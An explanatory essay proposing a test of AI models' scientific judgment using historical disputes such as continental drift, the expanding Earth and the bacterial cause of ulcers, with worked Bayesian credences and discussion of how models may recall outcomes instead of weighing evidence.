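# Past scientific disputes as a test of AI judgment

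## What a test built on past scientific disputes would measure

People who ask an AI model about an unorthodox scientific idea often want a rough probability that it is true, given that most experts reject it. A test built on past scientific disputes is a proposed way to check how reliable the model's answers are. The tester collects claims that most experts once rejected and that the field has since settled either way, shows the model the evidence available while each claim was still in dispute, and compares the model's answers with the outcomes.

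A *dissenting claim* here is a scientific claim that most relevant experts rejected at a stated date. It is *vindicated* if later evidence settles the question for the field in its favour, and *refuted* if later evidence settles the question against it. The tester picks a *freeze date*, which is the cutoff for evidence in the test item, and assembles a *dossier* of the evidence and arguments available on both sides at that date.

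### Three judges

Three kinds of judge would answer such a test differently. A consensus-follower considers only what most experts believe, so gives every dissenting claim a low probability. A contrarian thinks that establishments resist new ideas, counts that resistance in a claim's favor, and gives every dissenting claim a high probability. An evidence-weigher reads the dossier and gives some claims a high probability and others a low one.

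A test drawn from popular histories of rejected genius would favour a contrarian who always sides against the experts. A Quartz article on discoveries that scientists rejected before proof arrived includes Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who spent his career trying to prevent a deadly infection on maternity wards and died in a mental institution before germ theory vindicated him. On a test of twenty such stories, the contrarian would get every item right without looking at the evidence. On a test of twenty discredited theories, someone who always sides with the consensus would do the same. With ten of each, both would score ten, which is the average score from flipping a coin. Most experts rejected every claim in the mixed set, so that rejection can't be used to separate the correct claims from the incorrect ones. A judge who does better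 than chance must be using other information, which the tester hopes is the evidence.

The half-and-half split is a testing device and doesn't reflect science as a whole, where a consensus-follower probably does rather well. An article in Scientific American argues that mavericks overturn entrenched views only in two fairly unusual circumstances, one of which is a young field with few researchers that is still developing instruments good enough to test its first beliefs. Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* tries to count failures of consensus on the scale of Lysenkoism, the false theory of heredity that Stalin's government forced on Soviet biology. It offers two candidates from scientific communities outside Stalin's reach, psychoanalysis and behaviourism. It counts whole schools of thought, however, and single claims may fare differently. There seems to be no census of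 dissenting claims that would show what share win.

AI developers have said publicly which kind of judge they want. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic says it wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. This describes the evidence-weigher. Elon Musk's company xAI published an instruction to its chatbot Grok with a different slant: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." A commentary on NDTV complained that a model would read this only as a very broad order to play down mainstream outlets in favour of something unspecified. The worry is fair, because a model that refuses to defer blindly could be weighing evidence or simply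 being contrarian. Neither company's wording shows which kind of judge its model actually is.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

*Credence* is the probability that a judge gives to a claim being true. A judge has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true, so about one in five of the claims it gives 20% should turn out right. A useful judge must also distinguish true claims from false ones, which calibration alone does not require. If half the claims in a set are true, a judge who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the dossiers.

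Bayes' rule describes how credence should move when evidence arrives. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one dissenting claim in twenty turns out right (an invented figure), so the prior odds are 1 to 19. A laboratory then reports a result that is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 10 to 19, a credence of about 34%. The claim is still probably false, but a judge who stays at 5% has made a large mistake. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the odds to 100 to 19, a credence of about 84%.

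If a test has equal numbers of winners and losers, a model that uses a sensible real-world prior will look far too pessimistic, even if it reads the evidence correctly. Starting from even odds, a model would reach 10 to 1, a credence of 91%, on the first of those results alone. The tester can tell the model the proportion of winners, or measure how far each piece of evidence moves its credence instead of where the credence ends up.

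Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did both in biology. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 short episodes. In each, a model reads up to sixteen published experimental results and states the probability of a related hypothesis, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a specific gene in one line of cancer cells. Half the hypotheses are supported by a direct experiment that the model does not see. The ratio of the model's odds after reading a result to its odds before is the likelihood ratio it implicitly gave that result, and the researchers could check this ratio against the outcomes.

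GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both since succeeded by newer models, ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three times in four, but on a standard score for probability forecasts they did no better than answering 50% every time. Their probabilities were too low. Instructing them to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly and made them worse at telling the hypotheses apart. Models also tended to change their probabilities more after a single result than the outcomes justified. Igoe and colleagues removed most of the miscalibration in an open-weight model by training it with rewards for accurate probabilities. The good calibration carried over to a branch of biology that they had left out of the training, but the ability to pick the true hypotheses did not. If the same holds for past disputes, a model could be well calibrated about geology and still be unable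 to tell which dissenting geologists were right.

In EDB-Bio, no group of experts had opposed the hypothesis about the drug and the gene, so a model had no such group to defer to or disagree with.

### Why consensus counts as evidence

An ideal judge would use expert opinion as evidence alongside the data. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes the Bayesian approach, in which a decision-maker treats an expert as an experiment, a mechanism that generates data, so an expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio like any other result.

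If an expert correctly judges 70% of true claims and 70% of false claims of a certain kind, she is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to reject a claim when it is false as when it is true. For a claim that starts at even odds, her rejection lowers the probability that it is true to 30%. If ten such experts judge independently and all reject the claim, the odds against it rise to about 4,800 to 1. Independence here means that, given whether the claim is true or false, one expert's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Experts who agree because they are all good at the subject still count as independent.

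Now suppose that nine of the ten took their view from the tenth. The ten votes then count as one, and the credence goes back up to 30%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which deals with groups of AI models that vote on an answer, gives the general rule. Independent judgments add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplications above into sums), while any number of perfectly correlated votes count as one. A false consensus can arise when one early, confident and wrong message spreads through the group, and the vote tally is the same as if every member had thought the matter through.

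Scientists in a real field fall somewhere between these extremes, since they share teachers, textbooks and instruments. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out the cost of such sharing for sources that give numerical estimates with correlated errors. A set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each further source, according to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, can fall very rapidly. The simplest case has *n* equally good experts, each pair of whom have errors with the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of one expert's error. The group is therefore worth

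*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3. A million would also be worth 3.3.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same results at the two extremes for experts who state probabilities. *N* independent experts provide *N* times the evidence of one, and any number of replicas add nothing. If the formula roughly applies to the ten experts who all said no, a correlation of 0.3 reduces the odds against the claim from 4,800 to 1 down to about 10 to 1. Rejection by most experts can therefore be near-proof that a claim is false or only weak evidence against it, so a good judge needs to know how the experts came to agree.

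A judge who has a dossier should discount expert opinion further, because the dossier already contains much of what persuaded the experts. If the judge weighs a failed experiment and then gives full weight to experts who rejected the claim because of it, the experiment is counted twice. *Learning from Experts* mentions the extreme case, in which a decision-maker might shift his opinion after hearing a yes-man repeat it back to him. Real experts add what they know that was never written down, such as which laboratories are careless or which attempts failed so badly that nobody wrote them up. In an old and crowded field, there can be a great deal of this knowledge. A judge calibrated to the evidence therefore also counts the experts' opinions, with a weight that depends on what they knew and how independently they learned it.

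### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of writing on "AI for epistemics", the use of AI to make people's beliefs more accurate. In January 2024, Lukas Finnveden pointed out in *Project ideas*, which credits many of its suggestions to the researcher Carl Shulman, that it is much easier to control what an AI has seen than what a person has. Experimenters could therefore check whether AI systems infer the right answers to questions whose answers they have never seen, and find out which habits of reasoning most often lead to those answers. Finnveden hoped that the successful habits would also help with questions whose answers are unknown, including some in philosophy.

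He made the fuller case for measuring these abilities that August, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He argued that good benchmarks give researchers a goal for years and show AI companies and governments what the models can do. He imagined using a capable model that had seen no data from the last 3, 30 or possibly 300 years as a "lab" for finding out what sort of reasoning does well at long-range forecasting. Both pieces also argue, more politically, that people may agree to trust a method while nobody knows which side of a live controversy it will favour, but that once its verdicts are out, those who dislike them have a motive to deny that it works. People could accept a track record on settled controversies before that happens.

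In a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans calls a model "vintage" if its training text stops at a chosen date, which might be 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. Experimenters could ask a model of 1989 to reinvent the web or quantum computing, or could measure how surprising special relativity is to a model whose training text ends just before Einstein's paper. Training on ordinary text only teaches a model to imitate text, true or false, so an AI meant to help people find the truth needs examples of high-quality answers to learn from and be marked against. Evans looks to the past because such examples are scarce. Human raters can supply some, but they may find the quality of a scientific proposal hard to judge, whereas the quality of many past proposals is already known.

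Finnveden and Evans were thinking mainly of forecasts and inventions. Disputes also involve an established professional consensus, which most forecasting questions lack.

### Models that know the ending

A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date at which its training text officially ends. For the models people use today, that date falls years or decades after any famous dispute was settled, so their training text includes the outcome. *Hindsight leakage* is any route by which knowledge of the outcome reaches the model or the dossier. It is the central difficulty of the proposal, because a model that only recalls who won will appear to be excellent at weighing evidence.

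As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dataset of vindicated and refuted dissenting claims for testing AI models. The closest test that uses real disputes is a small experiment in an appendix to *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026). The experimenters gave a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI five pairs of rival accounts, three from history and two they had constructed. The model had to pick the account that was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's was of Lorentz's theory. One historical pair set quasicrystals, ordered solids whose pattern never repeats, against Linus Pauling's view that the same data came from twinned ordinary crystals. With the names left in, the model was right in 87% of sixty trials. With every identifying term replaced, it was right in 48%, about what guessing would give (50%). On quasicrystals, its accuracy fell from 100% to 50%.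 The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling answers rather than judging the accounts.

That is probably right in outline, but the evidence is thin. Sixty trials on five episodes are not sixty independent tests, because results on the same episode may be correlated. Renaming also lowered the model's score from 83% to 25% on the two constructed pairs. Those pairs presumably appear in no history book, so the renaming must have removed something besides memory, perhaps the meanings that the model needed in order to reason at all. On the pair about relativity, the model scored 100% even after the renaming. The test also asked the model to pick out a reinterpretation, which is a different task from giving a credence.

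Leakage can also be subtler than a remembered verdict. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a pilot in astronomy in which several systems proposed research questions and the experimenters looked for them in the literature of 2021 to 2026. The questions from a plain language model resembled the later papers most closely, with a similarity of 0.732 against 0.593 to 0.668 for the other systems, but the papers fully answered none of them. The model had apparently absorbed the language of later astronomy without proposing anything that astronomers could check. A grader looking for insight in a model's reasoning could easily mistake this fluency for judgment.

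## Continental drift and the expanding Earth as a worked pair

In the 1950s, geologists who doubted that the continents had always been where they are now had two unorthodox theories to choose from. Continental drift held that the continents had moved across a globe of constant size, while Earth expansion held that the globe had grown and carried them apart. Both explained why the coasts of South America and Africa look as if they were once joined, and most geologists rejected both. Later evidence vindicated drift and refuted expansion. The two theories therefore make a good *matched pair*, which is a vindicated and a refuted dissenting claim that are alike in field, period and kind of evidence.

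A test item needs a precise claim. The drift claim is that the continents have moved thousands of kilometres relative to one another. The expansion claim is the classic version that Edwards (2016) describes in *Indications from space geodesy, gravimetry and seismology for slow Earth expansion*: the Earth's radius was once between half and two-thirds of its present value, and the continents covered the whole surface. Continents on an expanding globe also move apart, so a judge who gives the expansion claim a probability of 40% and the drift claim 30% has made a mistake whatever the evidence is.

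### The dossier for 1926

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, first thought of drift in 1910 while looking at a world map, but dropped the idea because it seemed improbable. He returned to it the next autumn after he chanced on a survey of fossil evidence for an old land connection between Brazil and Africa, as he recalls in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (Wegener, 1922).

Each bulge in the Brazilian coast matches a bay of the same shape in the African coast, and Wegener checked the sizes with compasses on a globe. He then matched mountain belts, rocks and fossils across the ocean, and compared the result to a torn newspaper whose lines of print continue across the tear. Ancient climates were perhaps his best evidence. About 300 million years ago, ice sheets covered parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. Wegener argued that a shift of the poles alone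 could not explain this, because these lands are too far apart today to all fit into one cold zone, but they would fit if the continents had once lain together.

The orthodox alternatives also had problems. Many geologists had thought that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, and that whole continents had sunk to become ocean floor. According to Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, three discoveries had undermined this view by the early twentieth century. Folded rocks in the Alps and the Appalachians implied far more shrinkage than cooling could cause, radioactivity gave the Earth a source of heat, and gravity surveys showed that mountains float on denser rock below. Floating continents can't easily sink, which made it hard to explain similar fossils on both sides of the Atlantic by a lost continent that once connected them.

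The physical case against drift was also serious. Wegener proposed two forces, a slight push away from the poles caused by the Earth's spin and a westward drag. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued that they were far too weak to drive continents through solid rock. Wegener replied that rock can flow given enough time. Scandinavia had lost its ice sheet about 10,000 years earlier and was still rising by a metre a century. This was good evidence that the rock underneath could yield, but scientists knew what force was lifting Scandinavia and knew of no comparable force that acted sideways.

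In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium in New York on continental drift. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, reprints the abstracts of all fifteen papers from the printed volume. Of the fourteen authors, seven appear to oppose drift, five favour some form of it and two fall in between. All seven opponents were among the nine Americans. The organiser, the Dutch geologist W. A. J. M. van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured drift, as did Wegener, who contributed two short notes. European geologists were generally more receptive, so the claim that most experts rejected drift is safest when limited to America.

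The seven opponents were not independent judges. Charles Schuchert and Chester Longwell were colleagues at Yale, and Schuchert included hostile quotations from Edward Berry, another of the seven, in his paper. If the seven opponents' errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would be equivalent to two and a half independent experts under the previous section's formula for dependent experts.

Their arguments varied widely in quality. Longwell slid a map of Australia into the Arabian Sea and got a decent fit, a sensible control meant to show that coasts can match by accident. But he admitted that only the outlines suggested Australia had ever been there, whereas Schuchert's own table for South America and Africa listed shared mountain-building, glacial deposits, fossil plants and a fossil reptile. Schuchert called these "striking similarities or identities" but judged them slender evidence. He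 gave more weight to the African reptiles that nobody had found in South America, although absent fossils may only mean that nobody has dug in the right place. He also called a belt of sediment in Brazil "a crushing blow" to drift because it seemed to have no continuation in Africa. Krill reports that geologists later found the continuation.

In one short paper, the Dutch geologist G. A. F. Molengraaff came close to the modern view. He proposed that the volcanic ridge down the middle of the Atlantic marked where America and Africa had split, and that America had moved west from it and Africa east. Krill found no opponent of drift who took up the suggestion.

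The printed volume would be a risky source for a 1926 dossier because it came out in 1928. Schuchert's paper, for instance, quotes a harsh remark that Berry published in 1927, after the freeze date. Arthur Holmes's work on drift also came too late. Holmes, a British geologist, began to argue in 1927 that slow currents in the hot rock of the mantle could carry the continents. His idea was an early version of the modern explanation, so including it would make the judge's job much easier than it was in 1926.

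### Wegener's figure for Greenland

Wegener was proud that surveyors could check his theory. He believed that Greenland had broken away from Europe only 50,000 to 100,000 years ago, so he expected the distance between them to be growing by tens of metres a year. Expeditions had measured the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. The results implied that it had moved west by 420 metres in the first interval, or 9 metres a year, and by 1,190 metres in the second, or 32 metres a year. According to Oreskes, plates move at 3 to 10 centimetres a year, so 32 metres a year was at least 300 times too fast.

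Greenland's apparent shift between 1870 and 1907 was a measurement error, but it looked like strong evidence of movement. The reported mean errors were 124 metres for 1870 and 256 metres for 1907, which combine to √(124² + 256²), or about 284 metres. The apparent shift was 4.2 times as large. If errors follow a normal distribution, a result like this is about 6,000 times as probable if Greenland had moved that far as if it had stayed still. Taken at face value, that likelihood ratio would raise a 5% credence in the movement to 99.7%.

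A careful judge could have suspected this in 1926. All three expeditions had relied on observations of the Moon, a much less precise method than comparing clocks by radio. F. Burmeister had objected in 1921 that the true error in such a short series could be as large as the whole shift. Suppose there was one chance in five that the method had an undetected error of that size. The likelihood ratio then could not be much above 5, however small the reported errors were. The two intervals also gave rates that differed more than threefold, which is odd for a steady drift. Drift didn't require such high speeds either, and Wegener's own estimate for the South Atlantic was about 20 centimetres a year. Together, these points make the ratio roughly 1, so the measurements should not have changed anyone's confidence in drift.

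Better evidence came too late for this dossier. Salomon-Calvi's *Epeirophorese* (1931) printed a letter from a geodesist who thought nothing final could yet be said about the longitudes. The Danish Geodetic Survey measured the longitude of a site in west Greenland in 1927 and again in 1936, from the same pillar and with a first-class instrument, and got practically the same result both times.

Wegener's late date for the break also left him open to an objection about the last ice age. Science News (1933) reported the Canadian geologist A. P. Coleman's point that the ice sheets of America and Europe both reached the Atlantic, which they could hardly have done if the ocean had still been closed, as Wegener proposed. Coleman was right, because the break was much older than Wegener thought. His objection refuted Wegener's date for the break but not continental drift.

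A model that counts the Greenland measurements as strong support for drift relies too much on their reported error margins. One that dismisses them because continents move only a few centimetres a year is using knowledge that nobody had in 1926.

### The dossier for 1958

Between the wars, Holmes's currents weakened the complaint that drift had no possible cause. But in 1933 Schuchert and Bailey Willis, a fellow opponent of drift, gave geologists another way to explain the fossils. They proposed that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen, let animals and plants across, and then subsided. Oreskes calls the idea patently ad hoc, since the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but it was popular. It also exposed a weakness in the newspaper comparison. A single land bridge would account for a hundred matching species, so they shouldn't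 be counted like a hundred separate lines of print.

The new evidence in the 1950s came from magnetism. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. The field is horizontal near the equator and steepens towards the poles, according to a simple rule:

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

A rock that formed at 30° north therefore has a magnetic dip of about 49°. If a geologist finds the same dip in an old rock that now lies at 60°, either the rock or the pole has moved. British groups led by P. M. S. Blackett and S. K. Runcorn found many such mismatches.

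At first geophysicists preferred to think that the pole had moved, which allows the continents to keep their places relative to each other. If only the pole moved, rocks of the same age on every continent should point to the same ancient pole, but if the continents moved separately, the rocks should point to different poles. Oreskes writes that by the late 1950s comparisons with India and Australia favoured moving continents.

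A cautious reader could still have doubted the magnetic evidence. Bornmann and Marx (2011), in *The Anna Karenina principle*, note that chemical changes could have altered the magnetism long after the rocks formed. Most American geologists still believed in fixed continents. This is the most interesting of the three dates because drift had real evidence from a new source, but a reasonable person could still have accepted or rejected it.

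### The dossier for 1966

The deciding evidence came from the sea floor. In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that hot rock rises at the mid-ocean ridges and forms new crust, which spreads outwards and eventually descends at the ocean trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile learned that the Earth's magnetic field sometimes reverses. Lawrence Morley in Canada and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain combined the two ideas to make a prediction. Lava that cools at a ridge takes on the direction of the field at the time, splits, and moves away on both sides. The sea floor should therefore have parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, mirrored across the ridge. If the sea floor spreads at a steady rate, the widths of the stripes should be proportional to the lengths of the intervals between reversals.

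By 1966, surveys had confirmed the prediction that the magnetic pattern on one side of a ridge would mirror the pattern on the other. Chemical change might explain a few odd magnetic directions in old rocks, but it is very hard to see how it could produce this symmetry. The theory of fixed continents gave no reason to expect it.

Opinion changed so quickly that most geologists had accepted moving plates by 1967. A tester who wants drift to count as a dissenting claim in 1966 would need to choose a date early in that year. Jeffreys, who had helped to found modern Bayesian statistics and knew more about updating on evidence than almost anyone alive, opposed drift until he died in 1989.

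### The case for a growing Earth

Earth expansion was a respectable minority view for a while. *The Earth expansion theory and its transition from scientific hypothesis* (Sudiro, 2014) describes it as part of the legitimate debate once problems emerged with the theory of a shrinking Earth. *Expanding Earth and declining gravity* (Kragh, 2015) dates serious attention to the idea to the 1950s and 1960s.

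The best-known advocate of the expanding Earth was Samuel Warren Carey, an Australian geologist who had defended drift when few others did. When he reassembled the continents on a globe of the present size, wedge-shaped gaps opened between them, and the gaps closed when he used a smaller globe. He also argued that the mid-ocean ridges were producing far more new crust than the trenches could absorb. Antarctica, for example, is almost surrounded by ridges but has very little trench. Bruce Heezen, who mapped the Atlantic ridge with Marie Tharp, at first took the crack along its crest as a sign that the Earth was expanding.

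Continental crust, including the flooded shelves, covers about 40% of the planet. The area of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so this crust would have covered a whole globe whose radius was √0.4, or 63%, of today's. Anyone in 1958 could have worked out that this smaller globe would have had a quarter of the present volume. If its mass was the same, the Earth was once about as dense as platinum and gravity at the surface was two and a half times as strong. If its density was the same, the planet has since gained three-quarters of its present mass. Carey thought the explanation might lie in cosmology. Kragh writes that some other supporters set the physical cause aside and relied on the geological facts.

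Drift had also lacked a mechanism, so the pair can reveal two mistakes in how a judge treats missing causes. One is to reject any claim without a known cause, which gets drift wrong. The other is to ignore causes, which discards one of the best early reasons to doubt expansion. The missing mechanisms differed in kind, since drift needed a stronger force than anyone had identified, while expansion needed new matter or new physics.

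Three later kinds of evidence settled the dispute. First, geologists showed that old ocean floor sinks back into the mantle at the trenches (*subduction*), and seismologists have since imaged the sunken slabs. This removed Carey's main argument, because the Earth can make new crust at the ridges without growing.

Geologists also used magnetism to estimate the Earth's past radius. On today's Earth, two sites 2,000 kilometres apart, north to south, on one stable continent differ in latitude by 18°. On a globe with 63% of the radius, as in Carey's theory, the same distance would span about 28°, and rocks formed at that time would have recorded the larger difference in their magnetic dips. One estimate of this kind put the radius 400 million years ago at 102% of the present value, give or take 2.8%. Carey's figure is below that estimate by about fourteen times the stated uncertainty.

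The last kind was satellite measurement. The oldest ocean floor is about 180 million years old, so if expansion opened all the oceans, the Earth's radius must have grown by some 13 millimetres a year on average. In 2011 a team led by Xiaoping Wu reported that the Earth is not growing, to within 0.2 millimetres a year. Expansion still has a few defenders. *An expanding Earth*, a reply to Sudiro, calls the idea "very much alive", and Edwards sees signs of slow growth in the satellite data. But growth too slow to have opened the oceans would not save Carey's theory.

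### Credence over time

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how a reasonable credence might move among three possibilities: fixed continents, drift on a globe of constant size, and an expanding Earth. Each likelihood ratio is relative to fixed continents.

| Evidence | Drift | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| *By 1926* | | |
| Matching coasts, rocks and fossils | 5 | 5 |
| Ancient climates | 4 | 4 |
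| No adequate cause | 1/4 | 1/20 |
| Greenland longitudes | 1 | 1 |
| *By 1958* | | |
| Land bridges as another explanation of the fossils | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Currents in the mantle | 2 | 1 |
| Magnetism of old rocks | 5 | 5 |
| Carey's fit on a smaller globe | 1 | 4 |
| *By 1966* | | |
| Symmetric stripes on the sea floor | 100 | 100 |

A judge who starts with 94% on fixed continents, 5% on drift and 1% on expansion would then move as follows.

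| Date | Fixed continents | Drift, constant size | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| 1926 | 78% | 21% | 1% |
| 1958 | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| 1966 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| Today | almost 0% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The test item on drift is only about whether the continents have moved, so its figure is the sum of the last two columns. This is about 22% in 1926, 59% in 1958 and 99% in 1966.

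Expansion is rated highest in 1966, just as the evidence for moving continents becomes overwhelming. The magnetic stripes show that new sea floor forms at the ridges, as both drift and expansion predict, so they are strong evidence against fixed continents but don't help in choosing between the other two theories. The first estimates of the Earth's past radius appeared in the early 1960s, but the table doesn't include them until its final row. Adding them to the 1966 dossier would lower expansion's rating somewhat.

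The curve depends on these choices. If the geological evidence of 1926 was four times as strong as the table assumes, the credence in movement at that date rises from 22% to 53%. If it was half as strong, the credence falls to 12%. A test should therefore accept a wide range of answers for 1926.

### Were the geologists of 1926 unreasonable?

How wide that range should be depends on an argument among historians. Krill thinks that the rejection of drift was a scandal and that leading American textbook writers understood the evidence better than they admitted. Schuchert, for instance, quoted an English critic's claim that the mountains of Argentina would miss their South African counterparts by 1,200 miles, though Schuchert's own test on a globe had given a gap of no more than 350 miles. Krill admits that he set out to find a cover-up, and writes that "I found what I was looking for", so his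 account of people's motives calls for some caution. But the discrepancy over the mountains is damaging whatever Schuchert's motive was.

*American Intransigence* (2007) argues more narrowly that the papers against Wegener were not good enough to justify rejecting every form of drift, though many historians have thought they were. This seems right. Most of the objections were to Wegener's forces, dates or maps, and someone could accept all of those objections and still think that the continents had moved.

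On the other side, Bornmann and Marx argue that a science has to be conservative, or it would constantly rebuild itself around new ideas. Longwell argued similarly at the time that drift should be tested with "exceptional severity" because accepting it would mean giving up so much else. In Bayesian terms, this is a low prior, which is not irrational. Henry Frankel, who wrote a long history of the controversy, also defends the geologists. In his view, they resisted drift while it faced serious unanswered difficulties and accepted it once those were resolved.

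Oreskes offers a different explanation. American geologists thought that good science meant weighing several hypotheses against each other, and Wegener seemed to have picked his theory first and then collected support for it. Drift also conflicted with the model of floating crust that had worked well for American surveyors, and with the habit of explaining the past by processes visible today. The geologists had adopted these standards before they heard of Wegener, and had found them useful. Pellegrini (2019) contrasts this account with a blunter one that blames American chauvinism.

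Oreskes also says that the usual explanation for drift's rejection, the lack of a mechanism, is false, because several scientists proposed mechanisms. That is too strong for 1926. Holmes had not yet published his, and van der Gracht, one of drift's strongest supporters at the symposium, called the missing mechanism the most serious objection to it. But he also gave the best reason not to give that objection too much weight. When he was a student, eminent geologists had denied that huge sheets of rock could have slid over one another in the Alps. The sheets had in fact moved, and in 1926 still nobody could explain how. If geologists had recently been wrong to reject a movement because they couldn't explain it, the same objection to drift deserved a ratio more like 1/4 than 1/100.

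Geologists in 1926 therefore had good reason to think that drift was probably false, but not enough evidence to be nearly sure, so those who dismissed the whole idea were overconfident. A model that reads the 1926 dossier and gives drift a 25% chance of being true has done well, even though drift turned out to be real.

### Reading a model's answers at three dates

Testing one claim at several freeze dates can reveal whether a model's answers are based on how the dispute ended. Suppose a model gives drift 97% in 1926, 98% in 1958 and 99% in 1966. Moving from the starting credence of 6% to 97% on the first dossier would require evidence about 500 times as probable with drift as without it. The combined ratio in the table above is about 4. The only evidence in the 1926 dossier that comes near 500 is the Greenland measurements, which were wrong. The model's 97% is therefore almost certainly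 based on the outcome.

A contrarian model could also give drift a high number at all three dates, without any knowledge of the outcome. The expanding Earth distinguishes it from a model drawing on the outcome, because the contrarian model will give expansion a high number as well, while the other will give it almost nothing.

| Judge | Drift: 1926, 1958, 1966 | Expansion: 1958, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
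| Remembers the outcome | high, high, high | near zero, near zero |
| Contrarian | high, high, high | high, high |
| Follows the consensus | low, low, rising with expert opinion | low, low |
| Weighs the evidence | low, middling, high | low, slightly higher |

Expansion has no column for 1926 because Carey had not yet made his case. Roberto Mantovani, an Italian, had proposed a growing Earth in 1889, but there was too little evidence for a dossier.

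A model that weighs the evidence and one that recalls the outcome are hard to tell apart on the expanding Earth, because both give it a low probability. The tester has to look at which way that probability moves when the evidence from seafloor magnetic stripes is added in 1966. Weighing that evidence should raise the probability of expansion a little, whereas recalling that expansion was wrong gives no reason to raise it.

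A flat curve for drift is much better evidence that a model is relying on memory than a rising curve is that it is judging well. Histories of geology describe when each discovery came and how opinion changed, so a model that has read them could produce a sensible-looking series of 20%, 55% and 98% without weighing the evidence. One check is to give the model the 1966 dossier with the magnetic stripes removed. Its credence should fall to roughly the 1958 level. If it stays at 98%, the model was relying on the date at the top of the page.

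## Two more pairs from medicine and physics

A judge who flips a coin gets both halves of a matched pair right one time in four, so a test needs many pairs. Medicine and physics each provide a pair in which other laboratories could repeat the key experiments, whereas nobody could repeat the opening of the Atlantic. In medicine, a bacterium turned out to cause most peptic ulcers, but a virus called XMRV had nothing to do with chronic fatigue syndrome. In physics, quasicrystals turned out to be real, but cold fusion almost certainly isn't.

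### A bacterium in the stomach

Peptic ulcers are sores in the stomach or in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below it. In the early 1980s most gastroenterologists blamed excess acid, and most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long. Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, kept finding spiral bacteria in the stomach, usually in people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. He and Barry Marshall, a young doctor new to the field, came to think that the bacteria caused ulcers. The test item's claim is that infection with this bacterium is a main cause of duodenal ulcers. A good freeze date is the end of 1984, the year they published their main study. The name *Helicobacter pylori* dates from 1989, so using it in a 1984 dossier would leak information from after the freeze date.

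Marshall and Warren's study covered 100 patients, according to *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997). Only people with gastritis had the bacterium, and all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had it. If half of all such patients carried it, the chance that all 13 would is 1 in 8,192. The association was real, but the bacterium might not have caused the ulcers. It might have settled in tissue already damaged by acid. All 13 patients could easily have carried it in that case too, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was close to 1. Marshall and Warren admitted that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect.

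The acid theory also had support. In Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, the doctor Kimball Atwood notes that acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The theory's weak point was that ulcers usually came back once patients stopped treatment. A credence between 15% and 40% seems defensible for the end of 1984.

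Koch's postulates, the standard way to show that a microbe causes a disease, required microbiologists to find the microbe in every case, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease by giving it to a healthy animal. Marshall tried pigs without success, then swallowed a culture himself. A week later he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed gastritis, which cleared up on its own. He did not get an ulcer, though popular accounts often report one. Kao (2000), in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD*, writes that Marshall documented the formation and cure of his own stomach ulcers, and the ulcer also appears in the headline of Discover's *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. A tester who copied either account into a dossier would be adding a decisive result that Marshall never obtained.

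Better evidence came from killing the bacterium. In 1985 and 1986 Marshall, Warren and colleagues treated 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Each patient took either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, which harms the bacterium, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients who had lost the bacterium and in 61% of those who still had it. Within a year the ulcers had come back in 21% of the first group and 84% of the second. Removing the bacterium shouldn't make that much difference if it plays no part in causing ulcers.

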